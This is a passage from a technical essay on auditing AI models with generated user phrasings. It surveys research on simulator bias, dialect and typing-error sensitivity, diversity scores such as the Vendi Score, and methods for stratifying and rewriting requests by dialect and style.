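On the 2024 questions, the real queries scored only 0.016, so the ordinary simulator made the search engine look more than nine times as effective as it was. The real queries found nothing relevant in 86% of turns, and in 57% of those turns the simulator's query found something relevant. An auditor who required a score of at least 0.05 would have approved the search engine after testing it with the simulator's queries but rejected it after testing it with the real ones.

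Writing shorter queries removed only part of the bias. The bias became too small to detect only after the researchers fine-tuned a model by training it further on real messages. They also trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its success by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. No prompt brought the AUC much below 0.85, but fine-tuning reduced it to 0.45.

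Zerhoudi and colleagues' check with three human annotators suggests that their fine-tuned simulator differs noticeably from real users, although they conclude that the two can't be told apart. The annotators correctly picked out the human in only 4 to 11 of 30 trials, when guessing would have given about 15. They were wrong so often that they probably noticed a difference and misinterpreted it. The fine-tuned messages may have seemed more human than the real ones.

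The bias may also be smaller in a modern search system. Real users leave out what they've already said, and BM25 appears to have received each query without the earlier conversation. In the 2023 data, filling in the missing context raised BM25's score from 0.088 to 0.225. None of the simulators showed a detectable bias on the 2023 data, but it had only 41 questions, so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

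### Tone and format in medical questions

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite medical questions without changing the clinical facts. One version added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", and another added exclamations and words like "really". Four models and 36 medical students (called clinicians in the study) then decided whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive further resources such as tests. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

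The models' average recommendations gave little sign that style mattered, but the researchers concluded that the models' decisions about individual patients were less stable than the students'. They based this on mutual information, which measures how much the decision on the original message tells you about the decision on the rewritten one. This measure is hard to interpret here because the models almost never recommended managing at home, and when decisions hardly vary, mutual information is low even if they are stable.

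For example, a model that sent the same 2% of patients home under both wordings would be perfectly consistent, but its mutual information would be only about 0.10. Students who sent 40% home under each wording but reversed their decision for 20% of patients would score about 0.18, despite being less consistent. The study's evidence that models are more sensitive to tone than people is therefore weaker than it seems.

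The format experiment turned written cases into conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient, then summarised what the patient had said. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended further resources 20% less often. The models' averages changed little. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. If so, they weren't true paraphrases, and the students may have been right to respond differently. A model that gives the same answer to both versions could be ignoring information a doctor would use.

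### Dialect, second-language English and typing errors

The clearest evidence of a gap between groups of speakers comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o as the agent with real users on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

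The researchers picked equal numbers of tasks at six levels of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. That average happened to match the success rate of the Standard American English group almost exactly, but it was about 11 points higher than that of the African American English group. The study can't show how much of this gap was due to wording, because participants reported their own dialect and the groups may have differed in other ways.

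Experiments that rewrite the same question in another dialect control for those differences. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that rewriting questions in African American or Singaporean English lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These figures cover only questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English. They probably overstate the effect, because the models would have got some of those questions wrong on a second try even without the rewriting. Accuracy fell less across all the questions, including those the models had first got wrong.

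Effects on refusals are less consistent. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in Standard American English, while two other models refused almost no prompts in either. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), stating an identity could raise the risk of refusal on political prompts by 8.2 percentage points, but the increase disappeared when the prompt used dialect instead. If the rule under test requires the model to refuse, fewer refusals mean more violations, so a sample without dialect could underestimate how often the model breaks the rule.

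Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied the English of Chinese speakers. They had a model translate people's Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English at different levels of fluency. The five components of fluency, each rated from 1 to 4, were content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Across 34 models, a one-point improvement in a component raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from 1 to 4 on one component would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points.

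Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't reappear in the replies, but weak vocabulary and organisation did. Part of the difference in quality may come from missing information, since a low content score means the prompt develops its ideas less fully. The ratings of the replies are also uncertain because they came from another model, whose scores correlated at only 0.55 with human annotators' scores.

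The effect of a typing error depends on how it changes the meaning. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), replacing words with others that sound the same lowered average accuracy by only 0.004, from 0.609. Replacing characters with unrelated ones lowered accuracy much more. The most harmful kind of error reduced one model's accuracy from 0.615 to 0.531.

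*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing slips on different languages' keyboards and found that they noticeably reduced the performance of both small and large models. In the ibuprofen request, the misspelling "ibuprofin" is probably harmless, but a slip that turns the name of one blood-pressure drug into another could change the answer.

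### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Overall averages often change little when requests are reworded. For Llama-3-8B, the gains from some kinds of paraphrase cancelled the losses from others. But the effects cancel only when the sample contains the right proportions of each kind of wording, so a skewed sample can mislead even an auditor who needs only the average.

Some apparent effects of wording come from the way researchers score answers. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English texts and another on Spanish translations of them, then tested both on multiple-choice science questions. Under the usual scoring method, which takes the listed answer that a model gives the highest probability, the English model was 5.3 percentage points ahead. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The researchers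 conclude that the usual method had partly measured how familiar each model was with the wording of the answers.

That experiment varied the wording of answers, but scoring can also distort tests that vary the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues summarise an argument by Hua and colleagues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from probability scoring and rigid rules for matching answers. An auditor can make a similar mistake by searching replies for a fixed phrase. A model might write "blood pressure" to someone who asks in a full sentence and "BP" to someone who types a fragment. Both users get the warning, but a search for "blood pressure" would count the second reply as a violation.

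Newer models may also be less sensitive to rewording. In *JudgeSense*, rewording lowered agreement on coherence ratings by 29.8 points for the older Gemini Flash but only 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, agreement fell by 33.0 points for Llama 4 Scout, which is also fairly recent, and *JudgeSense* draws no conclusion about progress because the models also differ in size, developer and training. Many of the dialect and medical results come from small or old models, such as Gemma-2B and the original GPT-4, so they may overstate the effect on the best current systems.

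### Rankings, rates and group gaps

A skewed sample can still give the right ranking if the skew affects every system similarly, or if the systems differ too much for it to change their order. The evidence in *AutoSim* is often encouraging. The simulator rated the results of twelve search systems, and the researchers compared its ranking with one based on human judgements of relevance. They used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.66 for the 2023 questions and 0.91 for those from 2024 and 2025. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so 0.66 means that about eleven were in opposite orders and 0.91 means that about three were.

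However, the systems in that comparison searched with queries from the test collection, and the simulator only rated the results. The simulator could therefore rank the systems well despite writing unnatural messages, but the experiment doesn't show that unnatural messages would produce the right ranking. Similar systems were also hard to rank. For the six most similar in 2023, τ was only 0.33, which could easily have occurred by chance.

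An unbalanced set of phrasings can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A omits the ibuprofen warning from 2% of its replies to full sentences and 20% of its replies to fragments, while model B omits it from 4% and 6%. An audit that uses only full sentences will favour A. If half of users type fragments, A's true violation rate is 11% and B's is 5%. An auditor choosing between two similar models should therefore check whether the ranking holds on a smaller set of real messages.

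Absolute rates are easier to distort than rankings, because an error that affects all systems equally leaves their order intact but still makes every rate wrong. In this example, testing only full sentences would put A's violation rate at 2% instead of 11%, and B's at 4% instead of 5%. The size of the error depends on how many users' phrasings are missing and how differently the model treats them. The auditor can't infer either from the generated sample alone.

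Gaps between groups are at least as hard to estimate, because a simulator can represent some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the success rates of simulated and real users at each level of task difficulty differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Because these errors differ in size, subtracting one group's simulated success rate from the other's doesn't cancel them. An auditor who wants to know whether a model serves dialect speakers worse needs messages from those speakers.

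## What do diversity scores tell an auditor about a set of phrasings?

An auditor who has a language model write 400 phrasings will want to check that they are varied. A diversity score measures that variety with a number calculated from the phrasings alone. Some scores compare words, while others compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts.

### Scores based on shared words

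An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, describe as a standard metric for text, is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set

The phrasings "can i take ibuprofen" and "can i have ibuprofen" contain six two-word sequences, five of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 5/6, or 0.83. The ratio tends to fall as a set grows because common words repeat, so scores are comparable only between sets with similar total word counts.

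Self-BLEU measures how much each phrasing overlaps with the rest of the set. BLEU is a score from machine translation that compares a text with one or more reference texts:

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references, and b is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each phrasing with all the others as references and averages the scores, so a high value means low diversity.

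The standard formula works badly on short messages. For the two ibuprofen questions above, p₁ is 3/4 and p₂ is 1/3, but they have no three-word run in common, so p₃ and the whole product are 0. Self-BLEU would therefore score two almost identical questions as completely different. Stopping at two-word runs gives a more sensible 0.5.

Both scores also depend on exact spelling, so "ibuprofin" counts as a new word and random typing errors increase the apparent diversity. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, found that scores based on form were too high even for randomly generated sentences. They recommend scores based on content, which agreed better with a language model's ratings of diversity. That recommendation doesn't apply to a set of phrasings, because they studied sentences meant to express different viewpoints, while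 the phrasings are all supposed to make the same request.

### Scores based on distances

With embeddings, an auditor can calculate a distance between any two phrasings. The usual choice is cosine distance, d = 1 − cos(e₁, e₂), which is 0 when the embeddings e₁ and e₂ point in the same direction. For N phrasings, the mean pairwise distance is

mean pairwise distance = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over every pair i < j

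Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show that maximising this average can pile points up at the extremes. If 16 points lie in a square with sides of length 1, the average is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on top of each other in each corner. Spreading them evenly over the square lowers it to 0.71. An auditor who selected phrasings by this score could end up with many copies of a few extreme wordings and nothing in between.

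The Vendi Score estimates how many completely different phrasings would be as diverse as the set. Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology, where researchers calculate an "effective number" of species. The auditor first puts the similarity of every pair into an N × N matrix K, with 1 for identical phrasings, and divides the matrix by N. The score uses the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of the result, which are the numbers λ for which (K/N)v = λv for some non-zero vector v. None of them is negative and they add up to 1, so they can be treated like shares of a population:

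Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ), where 0 · log 0 counts as 0

Suppose four phrasings form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs. Two rows of K/4 are then (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) and two are (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25). Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 0.5. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives another 0.5, and the other two are 0. The sum is −2 × 0.5 × log 0.5 = log 2, so the score is 2. If all four phrasings are completely different, every eigenvalue is 0.25 and the score is 4. If each pair contains near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, the score is 2.44.

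Graph Entropy measures how evenly each phrasing's distances to the others are distributed. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, give it as

fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

Graph Entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · log fᵢⱼ

Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, which is a drawback of dividing by each phrasing's total distance. The table shows the three distance-based scores for small sets, with similarity defined as 1 minus distance.

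| Four phrasings | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, no similarity between pairs | 0.67 | 2 | 2.77 |
| All completely different | 1 | 4 | 4.39 |
| Near-duplicates, every pair 0.01 apart | 0.01 | 1.05 | 4.39 |

Graph Entropy gives four near-duplicates the same score as four completely different phrasings if the phrasings within each set are equally spaced. Real phrasings are never so evenly spaced, but a very repetitive batch could still score well.

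Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity score. It should rise when the distance between any two items increases, rise when a new item replaces a duplicate, and change smoothly with the distances. None of the 14 existing measures they reviewed met all three. Mean pairwise distance fails the second requirement, as the corners of the square show.

The Vendi Score fails that one too, and it can fall when a point moves away from the others. In an example with three points on a circle, it dropped from 1.941 to 1.916. The score treats embeddings that point in opposite directions as alike, which causes the drop but is unlikely to matter for paraphrases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that meet all the requirements, but calculating them takes too long for most practical uses. They didn't review Graph Entropy, but the last two rows of the table show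 that it fails the requirement about distances.

### Variety, balance and disparity

A single diversity score combines several properties that an auditor may want to examine separately. In 2007, Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy, divided diversity into variety, balance and disparity. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) defines variety as the number of types present, balance as how evenly the items are distributed across them, and disparity as how much the types differ.

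The five ibuprofen messages at the start could each stand for a type: full sentence, fragment, dialect, anxious message and voice command. A batch of 100 phrasings with all five types has more variety than one with only two. If 96 of the 100 are full sentences, balance is low. A batch of full sentences, formal letters and business emails has less disparity than a batch of full sentences, fragments and dialect, although both contain three types.

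The Vendi Score depends on how evenly phrasings are spread across types, as well as on the number of types. If phrasings of the same type are identical and different types have nothing in common, a batch with 20 phrasings of each of five types scores 5. A batch with 96 full sentences and one phrasing of each of the other four types scores only 1.25. Replacing its one dialect phrasing with another full sentence lowers the score to 1.18, a change that an auditor could easily overlook.

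Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, address this by adding a setting, q, that controls how much rare items count:

Vendi Score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. In one of their examples, a set with four classes had an ordinary score of about 3 because one class was very rare, and lower values of q gave scores closer to 4. In the batch with 96 full sentences, setting q to 0.1 raises the score from 1.25 to about 4.05. But a low q also gives more weight to trivial differences. At q = 0, the score counts every eigenvalue above zero, so an extra comma could count as much as a different dialect.

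The Vendi Score is highest when every type is equally common. Users rarely produce the types in equal numbers, so raising the score can make an estimate of the average violation rate less accurate.

### How well the scores track diversity

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on a benchmark called EmbDivBench. They sorted the measures into four families, based on whether the calculation relies mainly on distances, the geometry of the points, their distribution, or a graph that connects them. For each component of diversity, they built sequences of five 10,000-item datasets in which only that component varied.

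For variety, they increased the number of categories from 10 to 50. For balance, they started with categories of equal size and ended with one that held half of the items. For disparity, they kept 50 categories but drew them from 10 to 50 broader groups, assuming that categories from different groups are further apart. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. The correlation is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. They repeated everything with five random seeds and averaged the correlations.

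Six measures reached an average correlation of at least 0.9 on all three components, with little variation between seeds, when tested on simulated clusters of points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy scored highest on the Wikipedia sentences, averaging 0.88 across the components, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, which Su and colleagues advise against using. Disparity was the hardest component to measure.

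No measure responded to just one component, so an auditor can't tell from a higher score what has changed. An auditor who has already labelled the types can instead count them and report their shares.

These rankings are weak evidence about phrasings. The Wikipedia categories were topics, such as anthropology and materials science, rather than styles. The sentences were 100 to 300 characters long, while "ibuprofin w bp pils ok" has 22. Su and colleagues also point out that some kinds of variation, such as formality, are matters of degree rather than neat categories. The benchmark tests only whether datasets are in the right order, so it doesn't show whether a rise from, say, 8 to 9 matters.

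The choice of embedding model also changed the results. Graph Entropy's correlation for disparity was 0.80 with the main embedding model but 0.50 with the larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on variety and balance with the main model but reasonably well on both with Qwen3. Its poor ranking on the benchmark therefore depends partly on the embedding, although its weakness at the corners of the square is a mathematical fact.

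### Which differences the embedding captures

Most embeddings come from models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues write in *IDIOLEX* (2026) that existing sentence representations mainly encode what a sentence means rather than how it is phrased. That is useful for a search engine but a problem for measuring how varied a set of phrasings is, because paraphrases all mean much the same thing.

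Suppose a meaning-based embedding gives every pair of the five ibuprofen messages a similarity of 0.9. Their Vendi Score is then about 1.5, as if there were hardly more than one phrasing. If an embedding that captures style gives every pair a similarity of 0.3, the same messages score about 4.3. These similarities are invented, but they show how much the score can depend on the embedding, even when the phrasings stay the same.

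A meaning-based embedding may also respond to the wrong differences. The anxious message probably stands out because it mentions a sofa and a stroke, not because the writer is frightened. A generator that gave each polite question a different backstory could then score higher than one that produced several dialects. This fits the result from Mehri and colleagues, who measured less divergence between real and simulated users when they embedded the messages themselves instead of descriptions of behaviour.

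Style embeddings are an alternative. Developers often train them to give similar numbers to texts by the same author. In *STEB* (2026), Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti compared 40 models of several types on 96 datasets, with tasks such as recognising authors and detecting text written by AI. Most style embeddings beat the best meaning-based embedding, but no model was best at everything.

In one of their tests, which is directly relevant to phrasings, a model has to match texts by style while ignoring a decoy with the same topic but an unrelated style. StyleDistance, a style embedding whose developers used artificial examples to separate style from topic, was right 44% of the time. LUAR-MUD, which is much better at finding texts by the same author, scored 21%, and the meaning-based all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 15%. Authors tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so a model can learn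 to recognise them partly by topic. StyleDistance's score may be somewhat inflated, because its developers trained it on two of the eleven datasets that the researchers used to measure independence from content.

Only three of the 96 datasets concern dialect, so a good overall result is weak evidence that an embedding would separate African American English from Standard American English. Kantharuban and colleagues show that models can learn such distinctions. They trained embeddings on Reddit comments from regional communities so that sentences by the same author were closest together, followed by sentences from the same region. They also used a language model to label features of each dialect.

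Among Arabic sentences with the same meaning, those from nearby places had more similar embeddings than those from different dialect regions. Similarity of style correlated only weakly with similarity of meaning, at 0.19 for Arabic and 0.09 for Spanish. However, models were trained only for those two languages.

Short messages are also difficult because they contain few clues to style. When Kantharuban and colleagues used models to identify who wrote single Spanish sentences, the models were right 31% to 38% of the time. A five-word fragment may have too little grammar to classify reliably.

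Auditors can test an embedding before relying on it. They could take the full-sentence ibuprofen question, the fragment with typos, and a polite full sentence about taking antihistamines with asthma medication. An embedding that captures style should place the two full sentences closest together, while one that captures meaning will probably pair the two ibuprofen questions. A few dozen such triples, including some in the dialects of interest, would show whether the score reflects the differences that matter for the audit.

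### High scores that miss users

Even with a perfect style embedding, a batch can score well while leaving out whole groups of users. Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients write full sentences, 20% type fragments and 10% write in African American English. Batch A contains 20 formal letters, 20 business emails, 20 legal memos, 20 sermons and 20 rhyming verses, all asking about ibuprofen. Batch B contains 70 full sentences, 20 fragments and 10 dialect messages, the same proportions as the patients. If phrasings of the same type count as identical and different types have nothing in common, A has a Vendi Score of 5 and B has a score of 2.2.

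Suppose the model omits the warning from 2% of its replies to complete sentences in standard English, whatever the style, and from 20% of its replies to fragments and dialect. The true violation rate is 7.4%. Batch B would give that rate on average, while the more diverse batch A would give 2%. Swapping B's ten dialect messages for ten limericks would not change its diversity score of 2.2, even though the audit would no longer cover patients who write in dialect.

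No formula based only on the phrasings can fix this, because the same batch gets the same score whether or not the hospital's patients write that way. Friedman and Dieng present the lack of a reference population as an advantage, since the score works where no such data exist, but they say it should be used alongside a measure of quality.

Pasarkar and Dieng suggest that Vendi scores can indirectly measure coverage without access to the training data, because the scores correlate strongly with existing coverage metrics for models that generate images. Those models learn to reproduce a known collection of images, so more varied output may well cover more of it. But a model asked for varied phrasings can add variety, such as sermons and limericks, without getting any closer to what patients write.

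Nonsense also raises the score. Adding 20 strings of random letters to batch A, each unlike everything else in the batch, would increase its Vendi Score from 5 to 9.9. Questions that don't make the request can raise it too. In a meaning-based embedding, paraphrases about ibuprofen cluster together, so a stray question about hospital parking may be further from the rest than any genuine phrasing. An auditor who keeps the batch with the highest score could therefore be selecting for mistakes, so somebody needs to check that the phrasings make the intended request before calculating any score.

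### Finding duplicates and comparing generators

The scores are more reliable for detecting repetition. A generator asked for 400 phrasings may produce a few dozen sentence patterns with small changes, so the set tests far fewer wordings than its size suggests. A sharp drop in distinct-n or the Vendi Score from one batch to the next is a warning sign of this repetition. To find the duplicates, an auditor can calculate each phrasing's distance to its nearest neighbour and read the closest pairs. The average of these distances, called the Chamfer distance, is one of two measures that Su and colleagues recommend for variety. Graph Entropy is a poor choice for detecting repetition because it ignores the overall scale of the distances.

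Diversity scores can also help compare generators if everything else stays the same. The auditor should give each generator the same request, remove phrasings that don't make that request, keep the same number of phrasings from each, and use one embedding throughout. Equal numbers matter because Graph Entropy and some other measures grow with the size of the set.

Drawing several batches from each generator also helps. If one generator scores about 9 and another about 14, while batches from the same generator differ by about 1, the second generator's phrasings are more varied in whatever the embedding captures. That doesn't make them more like users' phrasings. Nieth and colleagues found that models' conversations varied more than people's but were still very different from them. The auditor should therefore read some of the phrasings behind the higher score before choosing that generator.

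## How can phrasings be stratified by linguistic dimension?

A diversity score combines every difference between phrasings into one number, so an auditor can't tell from it that a batch contains no dialect or no typing errors. To avoid this problem, stratification divides phrasings into kinds, called strata. The auditor decides beforehand which strata the test needs, collects each one separately and reports a violation rate for each. For the ibuprofen request, the strata might be fragments, polite full sentences and messages in African American English. This method requires choosing useful strata and checking that the phrasings in each one have the features that define it.

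### Eight dimensions of wording

An auditor can define strata along at least eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Example | How to produce it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | "Can I take Advil with my blood-pressure tablets?" | Swap words from a fixed list | List the changed words and have a reader confirm the meaning |
| Syntax | "Can ibuprofen be taken with blood-pressure pills?" | Make one grammatical change | Run a grammar parser |
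| Register | "Kindly advise whether ibuprofen is compatible with my blood-pressure medication." | Ask a model for a letter or a text message | Use a formality classifier |
| Dialect | "I ain't sure ibuprofen okay with my pressure pills." | Apply known features of the dialect, or ask speakers to write | Ask speakers of the dialect |
| Spelling and typing | "can i take ibuprofin w my blod pressure pills" | Drop letters or swap neighbouring keys | Correct the errors and compare with the original |
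| Length and explicitness | "ibuprofen + bp pills ok?" | Limit the number of words, or remove one fact | Count the words and list the facts that remain |
| Politeness and emotion | "Please help, I'm terrified. Can I take ibuprofen with blood-pressure pills?" | Add or remove thanks, hedges or fear | Ask several people to rate the tone |
| Language proficiency | "I take medicine for blood pressure. I can take also ibuprofen?" | Rewrite for a learner's level, or ask learners to write | Ask language teachers |

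Length and explicitness share a row but can vary separately. The example names both drugs in only five words. If the auditor shortened it further by leaving out the blood-pressure pills, the rule would no longer require a warning, so the message would no longer make the same request.

The dimensions also overlap. A formal letter usually has longer words, cleaner spelling and more politeness than a text message, which is why Biber described registers by features that occur together. An auditor should change one feature at a time to find out which one causes a failure, but keep the combinations found in real messages when estimating how often users meet that failure.

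Auditors have no general ranking of linguistic dimensions that would let them skip the less important ones. Subasic and colleagues sorted 50 grading prompts by six surface features, such as whether the prompt assigns the model a role and how it specifies the output. None of the six was consistently associated with higher agreement across models, though this may not hold for users' requests.

### Rewriting a request in another dialect

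Dialect is probably the hardest stratum to produce without speakers. One method is to write a fixed rule for each grammatical feature, as Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) did in *Multi-VALUE*. They started from eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists have recorded 235 features across more than 70 varieties of English. They wrote rules for 189 of these features, enough to cover at least 80% of the features of each of 50 dialects.

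The program first parses a sentence to find its subject, verb and other parts, then looks for structures that a rule can change. Colloquial Singapore English, for instance, has a passive that puts "give" and the doer before the plain verb, so the rule would change "The pills were eaten by the dog" to "The pills give the dog eat". The program applies a rule every time if eWAVE lists the feature as obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

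An auditor who uses rules knows exactly which features each phrasing contains and can make them more or less frequent. The individual rules are also fairly accurate. Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers check about 19,000 sentence pairs. Of the 92 rules that came up often enough to assess, 74 were more than 95% accurate, and the least accurate was right 82% of the time.

Errors accumulate when several rules change the same sentence, though. If each change has a 95% chance of being right, a sentence with eight changes would be entirely right only 66% of the time. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the rewritten questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, which has more features to insert. Twenty-nine speakers of Chicano English checked the rewrites, but only one speaker of urban African American English did.

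Ziems and colleagues tested whether the errors matter by comparing the program's Indian English questions with versions that speakers had corrected. RoBERTa, a question-answering model, scored 81.8 out of 100 on the standard questions, 77.7 on the corrected ones and 76.1 on the uncorrected ones. The rules therefore exaggerated the drop somewhat, at 5.7 points instead of 4.1. But the speakers edited the program's output instead of writing their own questions, so the comparison can't be used to find what the rules leave out. The rules don't cover vocabulary at all, and eWAVE is based on interviews, so its features may not match what people type.

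A language model can apply the same features more flexibly. Models asked only to write in a dialect tend to slip back into standard grammar, so *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave a model one feature at a time, with a guideline written by GPT-4 on when and how to apply it. A second model checked whether each change preserved the meaning, and the program discarded any that didn't. Questions received about two features on average, but many short ones, such as "What is 'coring'?", had nothing to change. Short questions about ibuprofen would often stay the same too.

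This method introduces mistakes of its own. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) traced one to a guideline whose example changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". The example was meant to show a change of tense, but the model learned to delete times, so "It rained on Monday" became "It has rained". A specialist in second-language learning had approved the guidelines. In an audit, the same mistake could remove the time of a dose from "I took ibuprofen yesterday".

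Oh and colleagues had native-speaker linguists re-rate the eWAVE features, and added vocabulary and spelling differences. The linguists' ratings of what users write matched eWAVE's for only 34% of features. In one Irish example, the earlier method had produced "Thou have any tips", which annotators considered archaic. The new version used "What tips ye have" and replaced "linen closet" with "hot press". Native speakers of six dialects preferred the new versions in about 99% of comparisons.

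That is strong evidence that the new method beats the old one, but it doesn't show that speakers would write such messages themselves. Both methods started from text that a language model had written in standard English, and changing the dialect doesn't make that text shorter, blunter or less tidy.

Speakers of a variety should do the final check, because a list of features can mislead a model acting as judge. In *DiaLLM* (2026), annotators compared text from a model fine-tuned on a regional variety with text from an ordinary version. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned text more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for British English, but only 48% for Australian English. For Australian English, a judging model given eWAVE's features chose the fine-tuned text 81% of the time. Each variety had only two annotators, so these figures are rough.

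### Where one dialect ends

Dialects have no sharp borders. Neighbouring varieties usually differ only a little, the differences build up with distance, and different features rarely share the same boundary. Speakers also use more or fewer dialect features depending on whom they are addressing. Even a program that inserts every feature it can will often leave a text unchanged. *Multi-VALUE*, for example, altered 85.4% of one set of questions for Indian English but only 21.6% for Chicano English.

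A single message can therefore belong to several dialects at once. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) argues for allowing several labels per sentence, for instance by training a separate yes/no classifier for each dialect. It cites a French corpus in which identical sentences had different dialect labels. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) reports that a series of shared tasks on Arabic dialects labeled each sentence with one country until 2023 and introduced multiple labels in 2024.

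Auditors can do the same, and put a message such as "ibuprofin w bp pils ok" in an "unmarked" stratum because speakers of almost any dialect could have written it. They will need speakers of every dialect being tested, since people find it hard to judge whether a sentence would be acceptable in other countries.

Current classifiers are a poor substitute for those speakers. Oh and colleagues found that the best models they tested correctly identified nine varieties of English only about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised 33% of the Canadian English conversations as Canadian and labelled 31% of them American. Newer models may do better, but short messages will stay ambiguous.

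To avoid the problem, an auditor can define a stratum by linguistic features, such as a missing "is" or the habitual "be" in "I be taking pills". Membership is easier to check this way, but the resulting violation rate applies to messages with those features, not to all speakers of the dialect.

### Five types of paraphrase and three checks

Chataigner and colleagues offer a more general method, called AUGMENT, which has a language model follow written rules and then filters the results. It has four steps:

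1. Choose types of paraphrase that correspond to how users vary their language. The study used five: changing prepositions, replacing words with synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style formal, and rewriting in African American English.
2. Write an instruction for each type, with examples and limits such as "replace only prepositions". GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote up to five candidates per sentence, best first.
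3. Test each candidate for adherence, meaning and realism. Adherence means that the model made the requested change and no other, which grammar tools or classifiers check. For meaning, the embeddings of the two sentences must have a similarity above 0.75. For realism, the new sentence's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds the text, must be less than 2.5 times the original's (twice for formal style).
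4. Keep the first candidate that passes all three checks. If none does, keep the original sentence.

Chataigner and colleagues compared the filters with human judgements of 4,452 candidates. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that annotators considered valid, and recall is the share of valid candidates that the filter accepted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

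In the table, the columns for unfiltered candidates are approximate, because they combine the annotators' results for the two generators.

| Type | Valid before filtering | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 90% | 93% | 90% | 91 | 95 |
| Prepositions | 70% | 89% | 91% | 90 | 82 |
| African American English | 75% | 83% | 76% | 79 | 86 |
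| Synonyms | 70% | 67% | 91% | 77 | 82 |
| Voice change | 37% | 43% | 72% | 54 | 54 |

For formal style, accepting every candidate would have scored higher than the filter's F1 of 91, because the annotators accepted about 90% of them. Precision matters more to an auditor than F1, because a model can always write more candidates. Filtering raised precision a lot for prepositions, somewhat for dialect and hardly at all for synonyms. More than half of the voice changes that passed were still wrong. The researchers chose the cut-offs that best fitted human annotations, apparently the same annotations they used for scoring, so the filters may do worse on new sentences.

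The human judgements are uncertain for some types, because the annotators agreed only weakly on synonyms and dialect. A better filter can't reduce this uncertainty much until the auditor defines a valid synonym swap more clearly or recruits annotators who speak the dialect.

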